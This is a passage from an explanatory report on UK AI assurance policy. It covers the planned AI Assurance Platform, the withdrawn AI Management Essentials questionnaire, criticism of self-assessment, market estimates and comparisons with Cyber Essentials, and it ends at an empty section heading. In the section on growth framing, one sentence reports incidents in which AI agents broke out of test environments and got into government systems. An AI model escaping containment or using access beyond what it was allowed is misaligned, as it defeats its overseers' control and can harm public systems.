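# The UK's AI Assurance Platform and AI Management Essentials tool: uptake, criticism and policy context

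## What was the AI Assurance Platform, and what policy did it serve?

The AI Assurance Platform was a planned "one-stop-shop" of guidance and tools for British businesses that wanted to check whether their AI systems were trustworthy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced it in November 2024. Its first new product was to be AI Management Essentials (AIME), a voluntary questionnaire for organisations to rate their own management of AI. The government withdrew AIME before publishing a final version, and no evidence has emerged that the platform ever opened as a separate site. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The platform and AIME were part of a policy that dates from 2023 and remains in place. The UK has no general law on AI and relies heavily on firms choosing to have their systems checked.

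### What AI assurance means

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for newcomers, defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how far an AI system can be trusted. The term "assurance" comes from accountancy.

Suppose an employer buys software to sift job applications. To measure how it treats men and women, someone runs a batch of old applications through it and finds that it puts forward 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 equally qualified women. To evaluate that result, they compare the gap with a benchmark, such as equality law, a technical standard or the employer's own policy. To communicate it, they write up the findings for whoever has to act on them, such as the head of recruitment, a regulator or, perhaps one day, a customer looking for a certificate. This exercise is a bias audit. Other techniques include impact assessments,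 which try to anticipate a system's wider effects, for example on equality and human rights, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a requirement.

A bias audit checks a product, such as the software an employer uses to screen job applicants. A process check examines how the employer manages that software, including who is responsible for it, whether anyone looked for bias before buying it, and what happens when a rejected applicant complains. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for an organisation's AI management system, covers processes, as did AIME. An employer can have a named owner for every system, a risk register and a complaints procedure and still use software that unfairly rejects women, while an employer with none of these may happen to use fair software. Even a perfect AIME score would therefore have given a buyer no direct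 evidence about any particular AI system.

The same UK government guidance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". For the bias audit, standards have to establish what "bias" means, how to measure it and how much is acceptable before the software goes into use. Nine months later DSIT conceded that many of the relevant standards were still in development and that it was unclear which measures sellers of assurance should follow, so some of what they sold in 2024 was advice by the government's own definition.

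### A framework that needs volunteers

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its plans in a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The plans were based on five principles for every sector of the economy. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust. They should be suitably transparent and explainable. They should be fair, meaning they should not undermine people's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. Somebody should be accountable for them. Where appropriate, people affected by a harmful AI decision should be able to contest it.

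The white paper proposed that existing regulators interpret these principles in their own fields, under the laws they already enforced, rather than under a new general AI law. The government reasoned that the danger of an AI system depends on where it is used, so a regulator that knows medicine or finance can judge it better than a single AI authority could. It called this approach "pro-innovation" because it hoped lighter, more flexible rules would leave firms freer to build.

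This design leaves a gap between principle and practice. The fairness principle, for example, forbids unfair discrimination but sets no test, threshold or sample size. Under the government's guidance, the principles describe "what" outcomes to achieve, while assurance techniques and technical standards show "how" to achieve them and prove it. Without a bias audit, an employer has only its word to offer a regulator, but the principles created no general duty to commission one. The less the government put into law, the more it depended on firms seeking assurance voluntarily, and therefore on their knowing that assurance existed.

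Labour took office in July 2024 and kept this arrangement for most of the economy, but promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models.

### The four actions of November 2024

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published on 6 November, set out the new government's plan for AI assurance. DSIT had commissioned an economic analysis, a survey of business leaders, interviews and focus groups, from which it identified three problems. Demand was weak because firms did not understand the risks of AI or how assurance could address them. Independent supply was weak because outside assessors could not access the models they were supposed to assess, and because nobody checked the assessors. Sectors and countries also used different terms for the same things. DSIT set out four actions in response to these problems.

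The AI Assurance Platform was a response to weak demand for AI assurance. It would help developers and users of AI, especially startups and small firms, find out which frameworks, standards and legal requirements applied to them. It was to house two existing pieces of guidance, the *Introduction to AI Assurance* and a *Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques*, along with a new "AI Essentials" toolkit modelled on Cyber Essentials, the government-backed scheme for basic computer security. The first tool would be AIME, a free questionnaire distilled from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. DSIT hoped eventually to build it into government purchasing. According to the UK government's press release of the same day, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, the platform would also give businesses clear steps for carrying out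 impact assessments and reviewing data for bias. None of this involved anyone checking an AI system. The platform would only point firms towards assurance, so its success would have depended on them going to someone who did the checking.

A second action, the "Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance", dealt with who would provide assurance. DSIT promised it by the end of 2024 and published it in September 2025. The case for it came partly from the focus groups, whose members said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. Yet developers were the largest group of assurance suppliers in the UK, because they had access to their own models. DSIT was also concerned that developers may lack the legal, ethical and sociological expertise that good assurance needs, and that their appetite for risk may differ from that of the product's users. Despite these concerns,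 the first new tool planned for the platform was one that organisations would use to assess themselves.

Under the third action, DSIT's assurance team would work with the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most capable models. AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Extra money would go to the institute's grants for systemic safety research, and DSIT would consider other ways to support the domestic AI safety market, possibly including capital investment.

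The fourth was a terminology tool. A carmaker's engineers talk of "performance testing", a bank of "risk management" and a recruitment firm of "ethical AI", while NIST's framework uses its own terms. DSIT had begun work with NIST and the UK's National Physical Laboratory on a guide to how these terms relate, so that a buyer in one country could understand an assessor's findings from another.

### Did the platform ever open?

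Sources disagree about whether the platform already existed on 6 November 2024. The report says DSIT was "seeking to develop" it. The press release says there "will be a new AI assurance platform", but a few paragraphs later it uses the present tense, saying the platform "brings together guidance and new practical resources". In the trade press, Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI assurance platform for enterprises* (2024) gave 6 November as the launch date, but the article draws on the report and the press release and describes no working site.

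In November 2026, two years after the platform was announced, the UK government's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a collection of pages on gov.uk, had an entry called "AI Assurance Toolkit", with resources for practitioners who want to learn how assurance techniques work. It had no entry called AI Assurance Platform. This does not prove that no such site ever existed, but there is no evidence of one. Most likely, the guidance stayed on ordinary gov.uk pages and the platform remained a plan. Descriptions of the platform as launched in 2024 are based on its announcement.

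### From preventing harm to promoting adoption

In January 2025, two months after the announcement, Keir Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, its programme for using AI to raise growth. In a later written statement to Parliament, DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), ministers said that the plan "included commitments to support the UK's AI assurance ecosystem" and that the third-party roadmap built on them. The aim, they said, was a world-leading assurance market that would increase confidence in AI, drive growth and make Britain the most attractive home for businesses seeking to adopt it. The statement does not contain the words "harm", "bias" or "discrimination".

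The government was already linking assurance to growth before 2025. Its February 2024 guidance called assurance an economic activity in its own right and held up the cyber security industry, worth nearly £4 billion, as the example to follow. The November 2024 report refers to growth on nearly every page, though it also names bias, loss of privacy and job losses as risks to deal with. The emphasis shifted further towards growth in 2025. The clearest sign is a reorganisation announced that January, which separated the officials promoting assurance to business from those asking the public what it would trust. Until then, assurance had belonged to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, formerly the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The DSIT minister Ian Murray (2025), in *Innovation*, a written answer to MPs, set out where the unit's work had gone. Assurance for the wider economy went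 to the AI Opportunities Unit, work on responsible use of AI in the public sector went to the Government Digital Service, and the team that studied public attitudes went to Digital Inclusion.

At about the same time, the minister explained the AI Security Institute's new name in the *Letter AI Security Institute*. The letter said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which the department's other work, including AI assurance, would cover. The government therefore made the assurance programme partly responsible for bias just as it was rebuilding that programme around adoption.

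DSIT put similar pressure on regulators around the plan's first anniversary. Kanishka Narayan told MPs in another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the department had written to 19 regulators in January 2026. It asked each to publish a plan by May for enabling safe AI-powered innovation, and to report every year on how its approach had enabled innovation and growth. The letters did ask for safe adoption, but the annual reports were to cover growth, even though the white paper had relied on existing regulators to apply its principles on fairness and redress.

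There is a serious case for the growth framing. When assurance is voluntary, commercial interest is the main way to encourage it, and a firm that will not pay for a bias audit out of conscience may pay for one to win a contract. Independent assessors also need income to operate. Distrust holds back useful products along with bad ones. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argued that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it, and that this trust had been damaged by recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. The committee does not favour light regulation of frontier AI, but it still saw exports of AI assurance as a possible source of growth and of influence over how AI develops elsewhere.

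DSIT's own findings support most of the case against the policy. Most buyers of assurance wanted to protect their reputation, which gives no reason to address harms that never become public. Consumers worried about a narrow range of risks, so their purchases gave firms no clear signal about other risks. No system existed for testing whether assurance tools worked, and DSIT cited a World Privacy Forum study in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or contained faulty measures that could themselves do harm. Members of the public judged trustworthiness by shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a quality mark. A growing market could therefore create a lot of confidence with little basis. Counting adoption and sales would not show whether that confidence was what the 2024 guidance called "justified trust", meaning trust in systems that deserve it.

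How much this matters depends on who suffers when the system fails. A bank that buys a faulty fraud detector loses its own money, so it has good reason to pay for a proper check. The woman whom the sifting software rejected has no part in the transaction that the growth framing relies on, and she will probably never learn what happened. The five principles of 2023 were meant to cover both cases. A market for assurance covers the bank's case fairly well, but it covers the applicant's only if a regulator, a court or a newspaper puts pressure on the employer.

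### The breakup of DSIT

Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government would drive the overall strategy. Other parts of DSIT went to an enlarged business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and to the culture department, which added "Digital" to its name.

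Responsibility for business adoption went to the business department, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). Ministers gave a fuller breakdown in a letter that the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* page dates to 8 September. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the business department would control AI growth, investment and infrastructure, that Narayan would serve as AI minister in two departments, and that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department.

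It is unclear which department now holds assurance policy, as the fact sheet does not mention it. The business department seems likely, since the assurance team had been in the AI Opportunities Unit and worked with companies, but it could also be the Cabinet Office, which has AI strategy. The work was still active when DSIT closed. As recently as June, Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) had reported a new body, set up with the computing institute BCS to build trust in AI and help the economy grow through responsible adoption. On gov.uk, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) now carries a note that it was first published under the Starmer government, but the note does not cancel the policy.

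The new government has not settled what it wants from the wider framework either. In a September letter to the chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were still examining how existing institutions and rules should respond to AI, and were considering the full range of interventions. The emphasis on growth has continued under the new prime minister. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised to unlock AI's opportunities "in every postcode", scale up British AI firms and keep the country safe from threats.

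The government justified breaking up DSIT by arguing that technology is not a separate sector and that technology policy belongs wherever it can have the most effect. According to Ball, Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, told his followers that DSIT had suffered from low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress. The technology consultant Rachel Coldicutt thought a quieter period might be welcome after years of breathless announcements. Ball worried that AI policy might end up spread too thinly for anyone to grasp.

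Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee that oversaw DSIT, was the most prominent critic. *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (Trendall, 2026) quotes her as fearing that policy would be fragmented and that departments would lack the capacity to give it proper attention. Three days later, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported her saying that embedding technology policy across government "has merit", but a fortnight after the change ministers had yet to explain what it meant in practice.

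Her best evidence was the last reshuffle, when the Government Digital Service moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in July 2024. Her committee found that the delays that followed, together with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung" the government's plans for digital services. That service is large, well known and has ministers who fight over it, whereas AI assurance was a small team that had already changed units once since January 2025, with a roadmap to carry out and a consortium a few weeks old.

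## How was AI Management Essentials received, and does self-assessment make firms accountable?

DSIT published AIME only as a consultation draft, on 6 November 2024. It took comments until 29 January 2025 and announced a year later that there would be no final version. Most respondents liked the idea, but several warned that a firm could get a good result by ticking boxes without anyone checking its answers. DSIT had hoped AIME could serve both as a test of government suppliers, where this is a serious fault, and as a private exercise for firms new to AI, where it matters much less.

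### What the draft contained

DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024) has 54 questions, counting sub-questions, in ten sections. Three sections cover internal processes: the firm's record of its AI systems, its AI policy and its approach to fairness. Five cover risk: impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias and data protection. The other two cover communication, meaning how people can report problems and what the firm tells customers and others about its systems.

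All the questions are multiple choice. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you have an AI policy for your organisation?" Others have the options "Yes, for all", "Yes, for some" and "Not for any", or are about how often the firm reviews something. The form has no room for comments and no request for documents.

DSIT based AIME's questions on themes common to ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the NIST risk framework. It tested a prototype in three pilots with companies, then held workshops with regulators, government departments and small firms that it reached through the trade body techUK. Completing AIME did not earn an organisation a certificate or show that it complied with any of the three sources. The tool assessed an organisation's processes, not its AI products.

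DSIT planned the tool in three parts: a questionnaire, a rating for each section based on the answers, and a list of recommended improvements. It did not publish the last two, so the public never learned what would have counted as a good rating.

### How one firm might have answered

A hypothetical 20-person firm sells software that ranks CVs. It bought the underlying model from a large supplier and built its product around it, without training the model further.

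Much of the form is easy for the firm to complete. It keeps a list of its AI systems in a shared folder, which DSIT's definition accepts as a record. It has a two-page AI policy that names the person in charge. Ranking job applicants directly affects individuals, so the firm has to answer the fairness questions, starting with whether it has "clear definitions of fairness". Its policy says the software must treat all applicants alike. DSIT set no minimum for what counts as a definition, so the firm can honestly tick "Yes, for all".

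Because the firm did no training of its own, it skips four questions about where training data came from and whether it was complete and representative. Question 7.2 then asks whether it has records of the full extent of the data behind the bought-in model. The supplier has not released them, so the firm ticks "Not for any". The instructions then tell it to skip question 7.3, which asks whether it carried out due diligence on that data, for example by requesting the supplier's own bias audit. A firm that admits it has no records therefore never has to say whether it asked for an audit. Other questions do ask, more generally, whether the firm can detect unfair outcomes and whether it acts against bias in training data.

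Question 7.2 was poorly designed for a tool aimed at small firms, most of which buy AI rather than build it. CIPL (2025), a privacy and data policy think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 member companies, told DSIT that few firms could answer yes to it. CIPL suggested asking instead whether the firm had reviewed whatever documentation the supplier provided.

Suppose an employer thinking of buying the software asks to see the form. It learns that the seller has a policy, a definition of fairness and someone to deal with complaints, but does not know what data the model was trained on. That last fact would lead a careful buyer to ask for a bias audit. But the employer does not learn whether the software treats equally qualified men and women alike, because the form does not require test results. If it saw only the section ratings, it might also miss the fact that the seller does not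 know what the training data was.

### What respondents thought

The government's response to the consultation, DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, covers 65 replies, 61 of them from the online form. DSIT reported that the "vast majority" found AIME valuable and its structure sensible, but it gave no counts for any question, so readers can't tell how many people "some respondents" refers to. Some of those who approved of the draft may not have read it closely. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland (2025) praised a question about explaining AI systems to external stakeholders and criticised another about the number of staff working on AI governance, but neither question is in the published draft.

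Respondents complained most often about technical language and about every organisation having to answer the same questions, whether it was a shop using a chatbot or a company training models. They wanted separate paths based on a firm's size and role, and thought DSIT's planned interactive version would make that possible.

The accountancy body ICAEW received feedback from small firms that had tried the questionnaire. According to its *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025), many small firms cannot tell whether a product they have bought contains AI. DSIT had suggested that a chief technology officer or an AI ethics officer might help with the answers, but small businesses rarely have either. ICAEW thought the draft suited technology companies, perhaps because of whom DSIT had consulted earlier, and asked DSIT to add "I don't know" and "not applicable" as possible answers.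 It also proposed that chartered accountants help firms complete the form, which would have created work for its members.

BCS, the professional body for IT, asked six of its members about the draft tool, and they disagreed (Penketh, 2025, *BCS’ Response*). Steve Sands, a security consultant, said it covered the essentials and that requiring ISO/IEC 42001 instead would be far more onerous. Luke Farley, who runs an AI consultancy, feared that the tool's title would lead small business owners to expect help with using AI, and that finding a compliance list instead might put them off AI.

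DSIT also asked about making AIME a condition of selling AI to the government. A week into the consultation, the minister Feryal Clark told MPs that public purchasing could probably drive demand for proven assurance practices. The "overwhelming majority" of respondents agreed that the condition would give firms a strong incentive, but most also thought it could harm competition by burdening SMEs. Responsible AI UK (2025), a network of researchers, expected no such harm because much of AIME matched data protection duties that firms already had. CIPL wanted buyers to accept certificates under other international standards as an alternative, which would favour companies large enough to hold one.

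Respondents also said that somebody would have to audit the answers if government contracts depended on them. Alan Brown, a professor of digital economy who contributed to the BCS response, added that vendors might give superficial answers unless purchasing staff knew enough to question them.

### Why the government dropped it

In its response, dated December 2025 but published on gov.uk on 6 February 2026, DSIT said it would not publish AIME and therefore would not require it in procurement. DSIT conceded that the scope was too broad and that one form for every size and type of organisation had "struggled to meet the diverse needs of different users". It also pointed to existing support, such as the BridgeAI adoption framework. In place of AIME, it planned simpler guidance for SMEs that use AI, limited to basic governance, but gave no date.

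These reasons better explain why AIME needed changing than why DSIT abandoned it. Respondents had suggested a fix for the single path, and DSIT had already planned the interactive format needed for it. The summary of responses includes the call for an audit, but the government did not address it in its reply. DSIT withdrew AIME because the tool was too broad and too demanding for small firms, and did not say that self-assessment was the wrong method.

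### Is self-assessment a form of accountability?

A firm is accountable when somebody else can ask what it did, check the answer and impose consequences if the answer is bad. A questionnaire kept in the firm's own files allows none of this. ICAEW, the bluntest of the named respondents, warned that businesses might simply say yes to everything because AIME required no evidence. It thought certification might work better if the government wanted proof of responsible management.

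Auditing the answers would have caught lies but done little about answers that were true but uninformative. Responsible AI UK noted that fairness has so many meanings that a firm can easily tick "yes" without its processes being fair. It also noted that the section on impact assessment mostly covers whether a firm has done one, not what the impacts are.

ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness even though outside bodies certify firms against it. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, standards or training. One auditor said that a firm could meet some of the standard's criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Because the range was so wide, the auditor said, knowing that a firm complied was not very useful. So an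 auditor checking the hypothetical CV firm's form would have confirmed only that a definition of fairness existed.

A poor AIME score would have had no consequences unless the government had tied contracts to the score, and that would also have changed how firms answered. A firm that fills in the form for its own benefit gains by admitting that it never checks for unfairness, because it gets advice on how to start, but a firm trying to win a contract gains by claiming that it does check. As more came to depend on the score, DSIT could have trusted it less without an audit, and firms would have learned less from it.

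People affected by AI systems would have had only a small part in this process. One question in the draft asks whether the AI policy sets out clear roles, and others ask whether outsiders can report concerns and who deals with them, so CIPL overstated its case when it told DSIT that the draft had no questions on accountability and responsibility. A rejected job applicant could in principle report a concern this way. But no question asks whether applicants find out that software ranked them, and people who do not know about the software are unlikely to complain about it. Affected people were not prominent in the consultation either. DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool*, the consultation's web page, lists businesses, trade associations, professional bodies, researchers and legal services as examples of respondents, but no trade unions, consumer groups or charities.

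Firms might also have used a good score as advertising. DSIT had said that AIME was not a certificate, but ICAEW expected some people to mistake a completed form for compliance with the standards behind it. Customers may be easy to mislead, since 53% of respondents in a UK survey cited by Groves and colleagues wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before they go on sale. Many of them would have taken a green rating on the CV firm's website for the result of an official check. Because DSIT withdrew AIME, nobody can say how often firms would have used it this way.

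AIME's defenders can reply that most of this criticism is irrelevant to the tool's purpose. DSIT designed it mainly for small firms that found existing standards too complicated, and for many of them the realistic alternative was no process at all. ICAEW reported that a couple of small firms had never thought of having an AI policy until they worked through the draft, and were now considering one. Brown saw the real value in "the thinking that takes place underneath the simple yes or no answers". Firms don't need an auditor for any of this, and paying for one would have made a free exercise expensive.

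The defence is sound, but there is little evidence for it. DSIT described its pilots but did not report whether any firm changed its practices afterwards. The small firms that spoke to ICAEW were also not convinced that the benefits would justify the effort. On balance, AIME was a reasonable teaching aid with some badly designed questions, but it would have been a poor condition for government contracts. DSIT could have published it as a teaching aid and ruled out requiring it for contracts.

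### The roadmap's partial answer

The problem is wider than AIME. In May 2026, Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reported that the institute wanted stronger independent scrutiny and had warned that many approaches to AI governance still relied on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure. But buyers of independent scrutiny need a way to tell competent assessors from bad ones, a question DSIT had taken up in its September 2025 roadmap.

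The department considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance. Professional certification or registration would apply to individuals, such as the auditor who examines the CV software. Process certification would apply to a method, such as the way an assurance firm carries out bias audits. Accreditation, which UKAS provides in the UK, would apply to the assurance firm itself. DSIT left certification of AI products out of the roadmap, so none of the three would certify the CV software.

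DSIT chose to start with professional certification, largely because it thought the market was not ready for process certification or accreditation. Process certification depends on technical standards, and many of those for AI were new and little used. A certificate might therefore imply that experts agreed when they did not, and it could hold firms to a method after better ones appeared. Process certification can also be slow and expensive. DSIT pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the cost has deterred many firms. Accreditation faced a similar shortage of standards, and assurance firms do such varied work that common requirements would be hard to write. UKAS was running a pilot for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, but little else existed.

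Starting with the people who audit AI is easier, but still difficult. Research for DSIT with the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors need to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance, and that assurance firms train their own staff because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. DSIT thought it was too early for a regulated professional body and promised a consortium to prepare for one.

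That consortium, led by BCS, started work in June 2026. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI and grow UK* lists the other core members as UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. During its initial one-year term, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium is due to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements for access to information. It will also make recommendations on data standards and the future of the profession. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK expects a certification scheme to begin with AI auditing, the most mature part of the market.

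BCS called for registration of AI assurance professionals before the roadmap appeared and now leads the group designing the register, so it has both relevant experience and an interest in the outcome. Groves and colleagues found similar interests in their interviews, where people from several organisations each suggested that their own was best placed to develop standards. Nearly all the interviewees supported some form of certification or accreditation, but the researchers concluded that it was "not a silver bullet". A registered auditor can help the employer only if somebody hires one, and the roadmap does not require anyone to do that.

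### What independent checking still lacks

Even a well-trained auditor needs a standard to check against, and New York City's Local Law 144 shows how hard it is to write a good one. The law requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and prescribes a measure called the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the CV software puts forward 18% of women and 30% of men, the ratio is 0.6, which reveals the gap. But software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1, which is nearly perfect, even though it would be useless for finding good candidates. Several people interviewed by Groves and colleagues said the law was an inadequate guide to risk for this kind of reason, though some still valued it for making audits normal. The interviewees agreed most strongly on the need for common standards, but did not agree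 on who should write them.

Auditors also need access, which according to DSIT's roadmap may cover a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm, its training data and the records of how the firm manages it. Some firms withhold access for fear of exposing commercial secrets or weakening security, and some do not keep the records. The CV firm also cannot hand over what its supplier never gave it. An auditor could still run test applications through the software and count who gets through, but it would be much harder to find out why women do worse and whether the bought-in model is at fault. DSIT suggested secure environments in which auditors could examine a system without taking anything away, and guidelines on what clients should share, which the consortium's work is meant to inform.

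The hardest problem is independence. DSIT's idea of a third-party market includes outside firms that sell assurance to the companies they assess. Groves and colleagues define a third party more strictly, as an assessor with no contract from the company under review, and call a contracted assessor a second party. In some other fields, a government may appoint the auditor. If the CV firm hires an auditor to examine its own software, it chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year if it dislikes the findings. The consortium's code of ethics is supposed to set standards for independence, but it will be voluntary and clients will still pay their auditors.

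## How many organisations use AI assurance when it is voluntary?

There is no reliable count of the UK organisations that use AI assurance. DSIT never published AIME, so it has no uptake figure, and the 65 responses to its consultation were opinions on a draft. The AI Assurance Platform probably never opened as a separate site, in which case it had no users. Any visitor numbers DSIT has for the guidance it meant to put there would show only how many people read about assurance. The remaining evidence is indirect and covers what business leaders know, what assurance firms earn and how companies manage the AI they already use. The closest test of a voluntary scheme comes from computer security.

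### What business leaders knew in 2024

For its November 2024 report, DSIT commissioned DG Cities to run an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Only 44% agreed they felt comfortable demonstrating that the AI their organisation developed or used complied with existing UK rules. Limited understanding of AI assurance was one of the biggest reasons respondents gave for lacking that confidence.

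The leaders were not asked for evidence, so a firm with test results and a firm that had never looked for problems could both have said yes. A firm that tests a great deal might have said no because it knew how much it had missed. In the same survey, 43% of firms said they had a limited understanding of both the UK's approach to regulation and other countries', which makes their views on their own compliance hard to interpret. The survey also covered only seven industries, so it does not represent the whole economy.

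The survey also covered familiarity with particular assurance techniques:

| Technique | What it involves | Familiar with it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be | 98% |
| Performance testing | Measuring how well a system does its job, such as how often it makes mistakes | 94% |
| Compliance audit | Checking whether an organisation follows the relevant laws and policies | 94% |
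| Bias audit | Checking whether a system treats groups of people unfairly | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | Checking whether a product or process meets set requirements | 61% |
| Model card | A short document on a model's purpose, test results and limits | 37% |
| Red teaming | Deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its weaknesses | 35% |

None of these percentages shows how many firms used a technique. Risk assessments are common in business, and a managing director may know them from fire safety without having done one for AI. The figures could also miss some use, because leaders in financial services preferred terms such as "risk management" to "AI assurance". A bank may therefore test its models thoroughly under another name.

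### What the market estimates measure

The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated for DSIT that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK. Only 84 of them specialised in it, while 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms and 33 were what DSIT called in-house adopters. Together they employed about 12,600 people and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of what an industry produces minus the goods and services it uses up.

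The number of firms depends heavily on which ones are counted. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT repeated the figure of 524 but also put the number of "UK-based assurance firms" at 161. In 2024, DSIT counted 84 specialists, compared with 17 in an earlier government study, and took this as a sign of rapid growth. Some of the increase may be because the two studies searched differently.

Supplier numbers are a poor guide to how many AI systems anyone checks. Part of suppliers' income comes from training and advice, which can help a client organise itself without any system being tested. One large audit for a bank may bring in as much as dozens of small ones. Developers, the largest group of suppliers, may be examining their own products. DSIT gave no figure for how many AI systems British organisations run, so even a full count of audits would not show what share of systems had been audited.

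DSIT estimated that possible demand exceeded the market's turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. Turnover means total sales, so this gap cannot be added to the £1.01 billion of GVA. The estimate is imprecise, with a top figure nearly five times the bottom one, and it describes what organisations might spend under better conditions. Still, it suggests that many organisations with a reason to buy assurance were not buying it.

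The 2024 report projected that the market would grow from £1.01 billion to £6.53 billion by 2035, or about 18% a year. The 2025 roadmap raised the official projection for 2035 to more than £18.8 billion, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. The lower projection assumes that the market keeps growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the barriers remain. The government's press release nevertheless presented the £6.5 billion as something that trust in AI would "unlock".

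The higher projection assumes that the UK deals with the barriers to widespread AI adoption, so it is largely a forecast of AI use. If ten times as many organisations used AI and the same small share of them paid for checks, the assurance market would grow about tenfold, but most systems would still go unchecked.

### Newer evidence on what firms do

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring what businesses do, and its sample represents UK businesses in general. The research company Ipsos carried it out between August and December 2025. It found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of this group, or about 7% of all businesses, had cyber security practices to manage the risks.

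The question was only about cyber security, so the hypothetical CV firm could have said yes without ever comparing how its software treats men and women. On the other hand, the share with such practices may be higher among actual AI users, because the group includes businesses that were only considering AI and had less reason to prepare. Those businesses may be a large part of the group, since an earlier DSIT survey, cited in the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, found that just 16% of firms had adopted AI by early 2025.

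Financial firms ought to be among the more careful users of AI, because regulators supervise them and managing risk is a large part of their business. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, meaning most important to them. The figure in 2024 was 35%, although the regulators warned that changes in the respondents and questions limit such comparisons.

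Only 24% of these firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on a Financial Times report. The percentages do not show whether those assurances were based on independent audits or only on sales documents.

The survey also found a gap between having a policy and acting on it. Among the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 94% had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported leakage testing or periodic reviews of their systems. Nearly all of these firms could have answered "yes" to the AIME question on whether they had an AI policy.

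These findings are self-reported, and the Bank and the FCA presented them as evidence about the participants, not a comprehensive assessment of the sector. They probably overstate how much British businesses as a whole use AI assurance. If banks and insurers with compliance departments mostly rely on what suppliers tell them, a 20-person company is unlikely to be doing much better.

### How Cyber Essentials works

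DSIT planned to model its "AI Essentials" toolkit on Cyber Essentials, so the older scheme is the best available guide to what a simple, government-backed check on AI might achieve. The government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014. It covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, security updates, control over who can use which accounts, and defences against malware. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) owns the scheme, and the company IASME runs it through licensed certification bodies.

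Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* describes the basic level of Cyber Essentials as a "verified self-assessment". An organisation answers questions about its security, and a certification body checks the answers before issuing a certificate. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the certification body also carries out a technical audit. Certificates at both levels last 12 months. If the CV firm said it installed security updates promptly, an assessor at the basic level would review that answer, while a Plus auditor would test the firm's systems. AIME included neither kind of check.

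Some government contracts require suppliers to hold a certificate. The Ministry of Defence's director of cyber defence, Eleanor Fairford, wrote in the ministry's *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026) that she had asked all industry partners to reach the lowest level of the ministry's own certification by 31 December 2026. That level includes Cyber Essentials for the business-critical systems it covers.

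### Who has signed up

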